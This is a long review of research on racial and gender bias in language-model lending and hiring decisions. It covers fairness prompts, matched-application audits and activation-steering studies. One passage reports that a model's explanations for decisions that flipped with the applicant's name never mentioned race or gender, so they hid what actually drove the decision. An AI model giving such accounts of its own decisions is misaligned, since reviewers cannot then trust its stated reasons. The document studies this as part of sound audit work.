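The same experiment also supports the critics. The instruction removed about 60 percent of the rate gap, and the remaining 14 basis points were statistically significant. For borrowers with a credit score of 654, the remaining gap was about 17 basis points. On the mortgage in the example, if the white borrower still paid 5.41 percent, a 17-point gap would cost the Black borrower about $36 more a month, or about $13,000 over the full term. A lender that checked only approvals would have concluded that the instruction had solved the problem.

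The legal wording removed about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the interest rate gap, partly by making outcomes worse for white applicants. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, while that of Black applicants rose by only 1.9. Interest rates rose for both groups, by about 18 basis points for white applicants and 7 for Black applicants. A smaller gap therefore does not always benefit the group that was behind, so an audit should report each group's results as well as the difference.

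Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction on one model, with race stated outright, and do not present it as a universal solution. An explicit label is probably the easiest cue for a model to disregard, and the experiment does not show whether the instruction would also have removed the smaller gaps associated with names and cities.

### Open models and simulated borrowers

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, studied five open models that a bank could run on its own computers. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those of real borrowers and asked each model twice for an interest rate, changing only the applicant's race. In a second version, the applicant had attended either Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 percent of students identify as Black.

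| Model | Rate gap, race stated | Profiles with different rates, race stated | Rate gap, university named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14 basis points | 23% | 1 basis point |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17% | 16 |
| Command R | 23 | 35% | 12 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42% | 12 |

Every average gap disadvantaged the Black applicant or the Howard graduate, but the averages don't show how many pairs were affected or by how much. Llama 3.1 70B gave both applicants the same rate in most pairs, so its average gap of 32 basis points comes from a difference of nearly two percentage points in the few pairs where the rates differed. Command R+ gave different rates far more often, but the typical difference was much smaller. The university comparison is an imperfect test of race because Brigham Young is closely associated with the Mormon church.

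When the prompt gave only race and a credit score, Llama 3.1 8B's gap was 59 basis points, compared with 5 when the prompt contained more information, and Command R favoured Black applicants by 97. In a simpler test with very low credit scores, Mistral assigned higher confidence to approving a Black applicant but quoted him a higher rate.

Cook and Kazinnik conclude that the models' gaps exceed those in human lending, but this depends on the benchmark. They cite one estimate of 6.5 basis points among real borrowers after adjusting for risk, which four of the five models exceeded when race was stated, and another of about 0.5 basis points. Also, this experiment isolates the effect of a race label in a way that real lenders' data do not.

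The researchers doubt that instructions such as "use no bias" are enough, because they may mask bias that remains inside the model. Instead, they tested a form of internal editing. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in "Black" or "white" to find a direction in the model's activations that represents race, and added some of it while the model processed one group's applications. When the applications gave full financial details and stated race, the average size of the difference fell from 32 to 10 basis points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 14 to 4 in Mistral, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The average reduction across all their tests was about a third.

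This does not establish that internal editing works better than an instruction. The study did not compare the two on the same model, and Bowen and colleagues' one-sentence instruction removed a larger share of the rate gap in GPT-4 Turbo. Cook and Kazinnik also chose the strength of each edit to minimise the gap on the same profiles for which they reported results, so the edits may work less well on new applicants. Because the edit applies to only one group, a lender would have to know each applicant's race to use it.

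### Reasons for denial

*Hidden in the Reasons*, a November 2026 audit, tested both the lending decisions of four small open models and their reasons for denials, which applicants need in order to know what to fix before applying again. It paired each of 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations with a copy set in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions. The models decided on both and chose from nine standard reasons for any denial.

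Averaged across states and groups, denial rates were higher in minority neighbourhoods by 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of that model tuned for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of applications set in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 percent of the same applications set in white ones. The impact ratio for approvals there was 0.69.

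Mistral's decisions look fair, but its reasons for denial differed with the applicant's race. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the minority version and 2.6 for the white one. It cited "other", an uninformative reason, in 51 percent of the minority versions and 8 percent of the white ones. The finance-tuned model cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about it.

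These gaps probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage. They also omitted credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so many of them may have been weak enough for a small penalty to matter. The prompt format also differed from the one the models were trained on.

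### Newer models

The audit is recent but tested older models. Vohra and Ravikiran tested lending as well as hiring on their five newer models, which include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models approved 56 percent of consumer credit applications, and no difference by race or gender was statistically significant after correction. Their ratings favoured Black names by 0.045 points on a five-point scale, a difference that is too small to matter for most applicants and was also not significant after correction.

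Morla and colleagues' AgentFairBench likewise found no significant disparity in lending. Tripathy and Buckmann also found even-handed mortgage approvals, though their study is more important for what it shows about the model's activations. These results suggest that large approval gaps are not typical of newer models when only a name signals race.

These audits are much less informative about price. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 credit profiles and never asked for an interest rate, and Tripathy and Buckmann's models could only approve or deny applications. GPT-4 also had no approval gap in Bowen and colleagues' experiment, yet it charged Black applicants 9 basis points more. Repeating that experiment on current models, with names instead of race labels, would be the most direct test of whether the price gap has closed as well.

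### How closely the experiments resemble real lending

No real borrower received a loan or a denial in any of these experiments. Most of the models were general-purpose and not tuned for credit, though the finance-tuned Llama shows that such tuning does not necessarily remove a gap. GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates tracked those of real lenders when the prompt omitted race, so its answers were not arbitrary. But it worked from about a dozen facts, without the documents and checks that a mortgage normally involves.

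Lenders also mostly assess credit with software other than large language models. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) describe government underwriting systems that do not take race into account. They find that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf chatbot, and Cook and Kazinnik call their set-up a worst case.

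A language model is more likely to affect a loan indirectly, by summarising an applicant's file or flagging a risk for a loan officer. Cook and Kazinnik warn that a biased summary could influence the officer's judgment even if the model makes no decision. Their experiment did not test this. A matched-application audit that did would have to compare the officers' decisions as well as the summaries.

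## Experiments with fairness instructions and other prompt-based corrections

Researchers have tried many fairness instructions since 2023. One such instruction, a single sentence, closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap in mortgage underwriting but only part of its interest-rate gap. Early results suggested that a well-written prompt could remove most of the bias from a model's decisions. Later experiments found large gaps despite such instructions when the prompt described a real employer, and in small models the instructions sometimes made decisions worse.

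### Why instructions seemed to work

Tamkin and colleagues made a version of each of their 70 decision prompts for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave them 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They measured bias in log odds, the same scale as the approval margin in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test. A trait's discrimination score is its average effect on the log odds, with a 60-year-old white man as the baseline.

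Without fairness instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and was harsher on people over 60. The effect of race was smaller when only a name suggested it. Several instructions removed most of the bias. Two of the most effective were stating that discrimination is illegal and asking the model to decide as if the personal details had been redacted. Each left an average bias score of about 0.15, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable decision to 54 percent.

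A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so the researchers checked whether the new decisions still resembled the old ones. The correlation was about 0.92, which suggests that the model still favoured mostly the same cases. But this is little evidence of how many it approved, because a correlation stays the same if an instruction lowers every score by an equal amount.

The test conditions suited the instructions, because each applicant was described in one paragraph that usually stated race and gender outright, and the instructions referred to those same traits. Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents such as résumés, or small changes in wording, could alter the results. Their data gave some reason for concern about wording, since the discrimination score varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions.

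### Adding details about a real employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether fairness instructions would still work in a more realistic prompt. They told models to act as screening agents and answer yes or no on whether to interview a candidate. They used more than 100 real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender.

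Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. A third required the model to check its assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs.

With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job locations and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows averages of the published results across the four instructions. As in the earlier hiring table, a negative gap favours Black candidates.

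| Model | Invited, simple prompt | Race gap, points | Invited, Meta details added | Race gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 |

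All seven models shifted towards Black candidates and, to a lesser extent, towards women. With the legal reminder, Mistral invited 30 percent of white candidates and 44 percent of Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment produced the same ratio, but with Black applicants at a disadvantage.

The models also became more selective, which can widen a gap by itself, but the greater selectivity explains only part of the change. Converting Mistral's invitation rates into hidden scores, as in the section on hiring audits, gives a preference of 0.09 standard deviations with the simple prompt and 0.30 with the Meta details. If the preference had stayed at 0.09, the greater selectivity would have produced a gap of about 3.5 points instead of 11.6.

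None of the instructions was a clear solution. Averaged over the seven models, the gap was 6.4 points with the instruction that forbade favouritism in either direction and 8.5 points with the longest instruction, a difference too small to show that either is better. Models told not to favour disadvantaged groups still favoured them.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but when they deleted it, the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size. The size of the gap was also hard to predict. When they replaced Meta with General Motors and told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, Mistral's gap fell to 5.7 points while Gemma-2's rose to 5.3.

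Differences also appeared without names, in a test where the researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymised résumés. Four open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory by roughly 2 to 8 points. The researchers acknowledge that a college can signal more than race, but the models treated these graduates differently despite an instruction about race.

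Every condition in the experiment included a fairness instruction, so the results cannot show whether the instructions reduced a larger gap or had no effect. They do show that the instructions did not eliminate the gap. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally supply. Gao and colleagues named the firm and location in their prompts and mostly found gaps of about a point or less, so a company's name alone probably does not produce gaps as large as those in this experiment.

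### Written reasoning as a remedy and as a check

Karvonen and Marks also asked models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision. With the Meta details in the prompt, adding this step reduced Gemini's racial gap from 8.4 points to 0.2 and GPT-4o's from 6.6 to 3.8. But GPT-4o became more lenient, inviting 80 percent of candidates instead of 59 percent. By the hidden-score calculation, its preference for Black candidates hardly changed, falling only from 0.17 to 0.14 standard deviations, while Gemini's fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

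Even Gemini, which had improved, returned to a gap of 7.2 points when the researchers added the top 10 percent rule. GPT-4o's gap averaged 4.6 points, which was large relative to the small share of candidates it now invited. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, it invited 6.3 percent of white candidates and 12.6 percent of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.5.

Other evidence on reasoning is also mixed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, rationales increased bias on average but reduced it in some models, and none of the study's four tests for a consistent direction was significant.

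Reasoning might still be useful if it revealed when race or gender had affected a decision. Karvonen and Marks tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for white and male ones. They examined the 63 résumés for which the decision flipped when the name and pronouns changed, and none of Claude's explanations mentioned race or gender. Three other models gave shorter explanations, and keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in those either.

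One of the 63 résumés belonged to an IT specialist with an engineering degree and long military experience. Claude accepted it under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected it under the name "Todd Baker". In both explanations, Claude praised the degree and the experience and criticised the résumé's format. It wrote that Williams's strengths outweighed the format, but cited the format and a lack of modern technology experience as reasons to reject Baker. A recruiter who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

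Random flips would not favour the same groups so consistently, so race or gender must have affected many of the 63 flipped decisions. Some of the flips may still have been random, with no such influence to report. A reviewer could not tell from the explanations which decisions were affected. An employer who wants to find this kind of bias has to compare matched applications.

### Small models that reject or accept everyone

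Instructions failed differently in two much smaller models. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on invented job and university applications. A job application listed the role, years of experience, highest degree, number of referrals and a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or white applicant.

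Let $D(q_i,r)$ be 1 if the model accepts an applicant with qualifications $q_i$ and a name associated with race $r$, and 0 if it rejects them. For $N$ sets of qualifications, the bias score is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sd}_r\,D(q_i,r)$$

where the standard deviation is over the four races. Qualifications that receive the same decision under all four names contribute 0. A three-to-one split contributes 43.3 and an even split 50.

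Before any instruction, Gemma's hiring score was 8.55, meaning that race changed the decision for 17 to 20 percent of the sets of qualifications. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised the score to 20.34, which corresponds to 41 to 47 percent of the sets. The table gives the hiring results for both models, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

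| Instruction | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: change in acceptance | Llama: bias score | Llama: change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | – | 26.79 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | −20.3 | 1.79 | +29.6 |
| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 20.63 | −36.0 | 1.30 | +29.7 |
| It is very important that race and other traits have no influence | 0 | −64.4 | 0.60 | +30.3 |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0 | −64.4 | 0.65 | +30.4 |

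Gemma had accepted 64.4 percent of applicants before and now rejected all of them, which produced the zeros in its column that look like perfect fairness. Llama's scores are near zero because it accepted almost everyone. Neither model was still choosing between applicants, so neither would be useful to an employer.

Reporting only the bias score would have made most of these failures look like successes. Comparing the new decisions with the original ones, as Tamkin and colleagues do, guards against this, and so does reporting the acceptance rate. Nguyen and Tan, like Karvonen and Marks, go on to edit the models' activations, but their prompt results already show that a fairness instruction can change how often a model says yes overall, and that in a weak model this side effect can outweigh the intended one.

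### Wordings that backfire or help only a little

Gerszberg and colleagues tried telling models to uphold company values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating every candidate fairly. The instruction did not reliably reduce gender differences, and in some models it seems to have created them. Without it, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly between candidates with different pronouns ($p = 0.26$), but with it they did ($p < 10^{-86}$). With one of the study's corrective prompts, a version of Llama 2 became up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. The paper dates from April 2026 but draws on a 2024 thesis, so the models it tested are old.

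One plausible explanation, which the study did not test, is that models treated the mention of diversity as a request to favour some candidates, although the same sentence asked for unbiased evaluation. The study's summary measure is also poor at detecting improvement, because it defines bias as 1 minus the p-value. If a prompt raised $p$ from $10^{-30}$ to 0.01, the measured bias would fall only from 1.00 to 0.99, even though the gap had probably shrunk greatly.

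Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found smaller but more encouraging effects. They translated Tamkin and colleagues' prompts into Dutch and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in both languages, varying age, gender and cultural background. Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans. The most effective instruction told the model to follow rules about equality, act as an unbiased expert and use a step-by-step procedure. It reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 percent.

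Instructions reduced bias by an average of 15 percent when the prompt stated a person's background and gender, and by 9 percent when a name implied them. In English, every instruction reduced bias in GPT-4o, but not all of them did in GPT-3.5.

The averages understate how much identity can affect borderline cases. With Dutch prompts that stated the applicant's background, GPT-4o's average probability of answering yes differed by at most 3.7 points between backgrounds. On most of the 70 requests, the probability was close to 0 or 100%, but on the ten where it was less extreme, the difference was 19.5 points.

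Huijzer and Chen also tested whether the models' summaries were biased. They had the models summarise the same requests, masked the words that revealed identity, and asked for a decision based on each summary. Hardly any bias remained in these decisions. The models had selected and phrased the information fairly evenly, even though their decisions on the original requests were biased. This is mildly reassuring for a lender that uses a model only to summarise files. But a real summary would usually keep the applicant's name, and whoever makes the decision could still respond to it.

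Sivakumar and colleagues compared a wider range of corrective prompts, but they tested them on pronouns and multiple-choice questions rather than applications. Their pronoun test measures bias as the average difference in how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" rather than "she". Llama 3 8B had a bias of 27.8 percent with an ordinary prompt. Asking it to answer again without bias, the method that had worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo on BBQ, raised the figure slightly to 29.6 percent.

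Two other methods did much better on this model. One poses the question with neutral placeholders, then restores the original words. It cut bias to 5.7 percent, while accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent. The other puts a reversed stereotype in the prompt, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. It cut bias to 9.3 percent, but some of the remaining bias ran against the usual stereotypes, so the prompt had overcorrected for some occupations. Neither method worked consistently across the four models or across traits such as age and religion.

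Earlier work on hiring is also inconsistent. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants and another in which the instructions hid racial bias only on the surface.

### Instructions to a model that writes the decision rule

A company can also ask a language model to write a program that makes the decisions. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini write functions that predict credit risk, income or reoffending from personal data. They ran each function on standard datasets, changed one trait at a time, and called the function biased if the result changed for more than 10 percent of people.

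They generated 100 functions for each setting. When the prompt told GPT-4o to use every available attribute, 62 percent of its credit functions were biased by sex, compared with 21 percent when the prompt let it choose the essential attributes. The table starts from the second prompt and shows the share of GPT-4o's functions that were biased under three alternatives.

| Task and trait | Model chooses attributes | Model first lists what it would need | Prompt names the protected trait | Worked examples with reasoning |
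|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, sex | 21% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Income, sex | 78% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Income, age | 99% | 93% | 0% | 6% |
| Reoffending, age | 82% | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Reoffending, race | 7% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model what a protected attribute is and which one was at issue eliminated measured bias in all nine combinations of task and trait tested. General encouragement to think was less reliable. Asking the model to list the information it would need before it saw the dataset reduced sex bias, but raised the share of functions for predicting reoffending that were biased by race from 7 to 80 percent.

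Examples and reasoning worked best together. For age in the income task, examples alone left 92 percent of functions biased and step-by-step reasoning alone left 89 percent, compared with 6 percent for the combination. A system in which one model wrote the function, another audited it and a third revised it reduced the figure to 47 percent. The auditor was given the measured share of people whose results had changed, information that an ordinary prompt lacks.

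Naming the trait works so well here because the model can leave it out of the program. A function that never uses sex as an input cannot respond to it directly, however complicated the applicant's file is, and anyone can read the code to confirm that sex is not used. When a language model judges each application itself, the name and pronouns stay in the prompt, and an instruction can only discourage the model from using them.

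But a score of zero does not rule out bias. The test changes one trait and holds everything else constant, so it cannot detect a function that disadvantages women through occupation or marital status. A function that changes the result for 9 percent of people also counts as unbiased. Neither of the study's two measures covers how well the functions predicted credit risk, income or reoffending.

### When instructions help, and which results carry over

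Instructions have worked best when the trait was easy to identify and the rest of the task was simple, as with the short profiles in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, the race labels in the mortgage applications and, most clearly, the named inputs of a program. Employers' prompts usually meet neither condition, because they contain names, colleges and career histories instead of labels, along with details about the job and how selective to be.

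The worst failures probably depend on the model's size. A fairness instruction made Gemma 2B reject everyone, but no such result was reported in the experiments on larger models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly all candidates under Karvonen and Marks's top 10 percent rule, but the rule was the likely cause, since the model accepted 39 percent under a looser limit. Nguyen and Tan's experiment is therefore probably a poor guide to how a leading model will respond to a fairness instruction, though it remains relevant to companies that choose very small models because they are cheap or can run on the companies' own computers.

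More capable models are not always fairer. In the Dutch study, GPT-4o responded to instructions more reliably than GPT-3.5. But in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both leading commercial models at the time, had larger racial gaps than the open model Gemma-2. The two commercial models followed the instruction well enough to pass the simple test but still favoured one group when the prompt changed.

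The direction of bias may also change from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found that it reversed after GPT-3.5-turbo, so an instruction that an employer wrote to protect Black applicants from an older model's bias could make a newer model's bias worse.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. The audits by Gao and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran found very small gaps in several 2026 models, but Karvonen and Marks also found very small gaps until they added company details. Researchers still need to test current models using realistic job and company information, with and without a fairness instruction. Until they do, an employer can learn more by submitting matched applications through its own complete prompt and applying its own cut-off than by relying on prompt wording that worked elsewhere.

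## Studies of what remains inside a model whose decisions look fair

A lender that tests its own prompt with matched applications may find no gap between groups. In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England examined the activations of a model that passes this kind of test, Google's Gemma-3-12B. It approved mortgage applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names at almost the same rate, but its activations for the two groups differed, and enlarging the difference turned approvals into denials. The researchers conclude that fair outputs can mask biases that someone could exploit. They show convincingly that the model retains information about names, but their evidence that this information affects ordinary decisions is much weaker. Their paper is a preliminary draft and does not state Bank of England policy.

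### Equal treatment of 1,500 matched pairs

Each application gave a name, credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). The researchers created 1,500 pairs of applications with identical finances, using 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names. Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. It approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so the finances did affect its decisions.

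Only 22 pairs received different decisions, a flip rate of 1.5 percent. Twelve of those flips favoured the White-associated name and ten the Black-associated one. With so few flips, an average gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points is unlikely. The approval margins did not differ significantly either, so the equal decisions did not hide unequal scores.

Tripathy and Buckmann believe that post-training produced this parity by suppressing a bias instead of removing it. They could not check this on the version of Gemma from before post-training, because it approved every application, however risky.

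### How the internal difference changes from layer to layer

For each pair, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted one version from the other. If $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the activations at layer $l$ for the two versions of application $i$, the average difference over $N$ pairs is

$$\mu^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B}-h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

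Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual names and leaves the consistent difference between the two lists. This difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then fell to about 8 in the last layer. The researchers interpret this as Gemma amplifying a racial signal, learning to ignore it and finally flattening it as a fail-safe.

The raw numbers exaggerate this pattern, since much of the difference's growth reflects larger activations overall. The difference was about 1 percent of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

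The drop at the end is also hard to interpret. Rescaling may account for part of it, because models like Gemma rescale their activations after the last layer and common software reports the final values after that step. The activations for matched applications also became slightly less similar in direction at the last layer, although one would expect them to become more similar if the model were erasing the difference.

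### Steering the decisions

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model processed an application:

$$\tilde h^l=h^l+d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Here $d$ is +1 to push the activations towards the average for Black-associated names and −1 to push them towards the average for White-associated names. The multiplier $\alpha$, which went up to 40, sets the strength of the push.

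In a sample of 100 pairs, Gemma approved 32 applicants with White-associated names. At the highest strength, pushing these applications towards the Black-associated average at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials. The same push had little effect in early or late layers. The reverse push, applied to denied applicants with Black-associated names, produced few approvals.

Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a sign of directional bias. However, Gemma denied more than two-thirds of the applicants, and many of those it denied may have been too far below the cut-off for an equally strong push to reverse the decision. Comparing how much each push changed the margin would show whether their effects were unequal.

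The researchers also took the difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. Adding 10 times the difference from layer 46 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the late difference is more than noise. They may be right, but the late difference also has a much larger magnitude, so adding 10 times that difference could be a larger change than adding 40 times layer 24's own.

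Two other models also approved both groups at similar rates while their internal differences grew. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best in later layers and mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. A single stereotype about Black borrowers therefore cannot easily explain both results.

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability below 50 percent, a sign that it was no longer doing the task properly. The researchers suggest that the model's smaller size may be responsible. Another possible reason is that the differences from individual mortgage pairs point in dissimilar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably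 when the differences from individual examples point in similar directions. Comparing the directions across the mortgage pairs would show whether this explains the failure.

The researchers also report that changing the wording or slightly retraining Gemma could introduce a racial gap into its decisions. This shows that Gemma's fairness is fragile, but it does not show that the original internal difference was biasing its decisions.

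### The within-race comparison and the search for a race feature

Any two names produce somewhat different activations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer approvals, so ordinary variation between names does not explain the main result.

One weakness of this comparison is that the within-race difference starts out smaller, so multiplying it by 40 gives a weaker push. A better control would scale it up to the same size as the between-race difference, or use a random direction of that size. The comparison also can't separate race from other things that may distinguish the two lists of names, such as social class or how common the names are.

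The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for specific features that represent race. These tools break a model's activations into thousands of features in the hope that each will correspond to a recognisable concept. At four layers, the researchers ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the name group after accounting for the applicants' finances. None of the top features was recognisably connected to race.

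The researchers suggest that racial information is spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. Another possible explanation is that the difference between the lists is not mainly about race.

The ranking method may also be a poor guide to what influences a model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the regression coefficients of features with the effects of steering them. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and 21 to 50 percent of them had the opposite sign, depending on the task. Even if the search had found a race feature, that would not have shown that the feature influenced mortgage decisions.

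### Representing a trait without using it

A model can hold information that has no effect on its answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates this with a small network that receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. The network computes $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$ internally, but its output depends only on $i+j+k$. Anyone inspecting the network could read off $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that value would not change the output.

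Researchers often look for information about a trait by probing, which means training a small program to predict the trait from a model's activations. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses the trait. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this more directly by removing the information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. As a control, it removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that this line of work found no correlation between how well a probe performs and how much the trait matters to the task.

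Steering is stronger evidence than probing because adding to a value the model doesn't use, like $i+j$ in the tiny network, would have no effect. Steering did change Gemma's decisions, so something in the model responds to the name difference when it is large enough. But the natural difference, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1, is about 1 percent of the size of the activations. A multiplier of 40 adds a vector roughly 40 percent of their size, and it is doubtful that any real name would produce such a state.

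The matched-application audit measured the name's effect at its natural strength, through every route in the model. Changing the name changed only 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions.

### Decisions that flip for the wrong reason

An artificial push can also activate parts of a model that normally do nothing. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how this happens in a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It chooses A if any of its three units is active. One unit's activity is

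$$\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

where the $x$ values are the activations it receives. Natural inputs in class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those in class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is silent for all four because the sum is never above zero.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input with a multiplier of just 1 gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's activity to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. The decision changed only because of a unit that natural inputs never activate, even though the intervention appears to confirm that the circuit uses this difference to recognise class A.

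Such a check on a real model could replace the whole activation at one layer with the activation from the matched application. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Editing one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for an answer by 46.7 percent, but replacing the component's entire activation with a natural one changed the preference by only 8 percent. In the mortgage experiment, replacing Gemma's activations at layer 24 would insert the natural name difference once instead of 40 times.

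Strong steering is not always misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on simple choices, such as whether "he" or "she" should follow a sentence about a king. They steered the models by adding average differences multiplied by up to 5. When this changed the answer, the change depended on individual neurons operating outside their normal range in at most 0.2 percent of cases.

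This is some reassurance about the method Tripathy and Buckmann used, but their multiplier was eight times as high. The difference between "king" and "queen" also determines the right pronoun, whereas a name should have no bearing on a mortgage. When Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in the models, their test detected 80 to 94 percent of the cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but less than 3 percent of those in which only the combination of neurons was abnormal.

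### What would show that a hidden difference matters

Tripathy and Buckmann's audit leaves open two ways the retained information could affect ordinary decisions. One is that opposing effects could cancel out. For example, a name might lower an applicant's margin because the model associates it with risk, while a correction learned in post-training raises the margin by the same amount. The audit would find no gap even though the name influenced the decision twice.

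A removal test could detect this. Researchers would delete the name difference at one layer at a time and check whether this changed approvals for one group more than deleting an equally large random difference did. If so, the information would be affecting decisions at its natural strength. Tripathy and Buckmann did not report such a test.

Alternatively, the internal difference may influence decisions only in some conditions. Karvonen and Marks found near-zero racial gaps with simple hiring prompts and much larger ones after adding company details. Researchers could measure internal differences under a simple prompt, use them to predict which models or prompts would show a gap, and then run the audits. If those predictions were better than ones based on the original decisions and margins, examining activations would give auditors information they could not get from outputs alone.

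Another approach is to look for what explains a gap that already appears in ordinary use. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this for hiring decisions with written reasoning, comparing versions of a résumé for a Black woman and a white man. On average across eight résumés, the kinds of sentences in the reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5 percent of the effect of race and gender. For example, describing a candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely. The relationship was significant for only five of the eight résumés, and it concerns written reasoning rather than activations. Still, the same approach could show whether an internal difference accounts for a gap that appears without artificial intervention.

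### Evidence from 2026

The closest follow-up is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* by Fuentes and Mueller (2026). They found a direction in the activations of three open models that separates statements by experts from statements by novices. They then asked the models work-related questions that ended with a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far the activations pointed in the expert direction.

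These expertise scores varied with the user's race and gender, while the reading level of the answers mostly did not. The scores did not consistently follow stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B's scores, for instance, were relatively high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading level is only one property of an answer, so the answers may have differed between groups in other ways.

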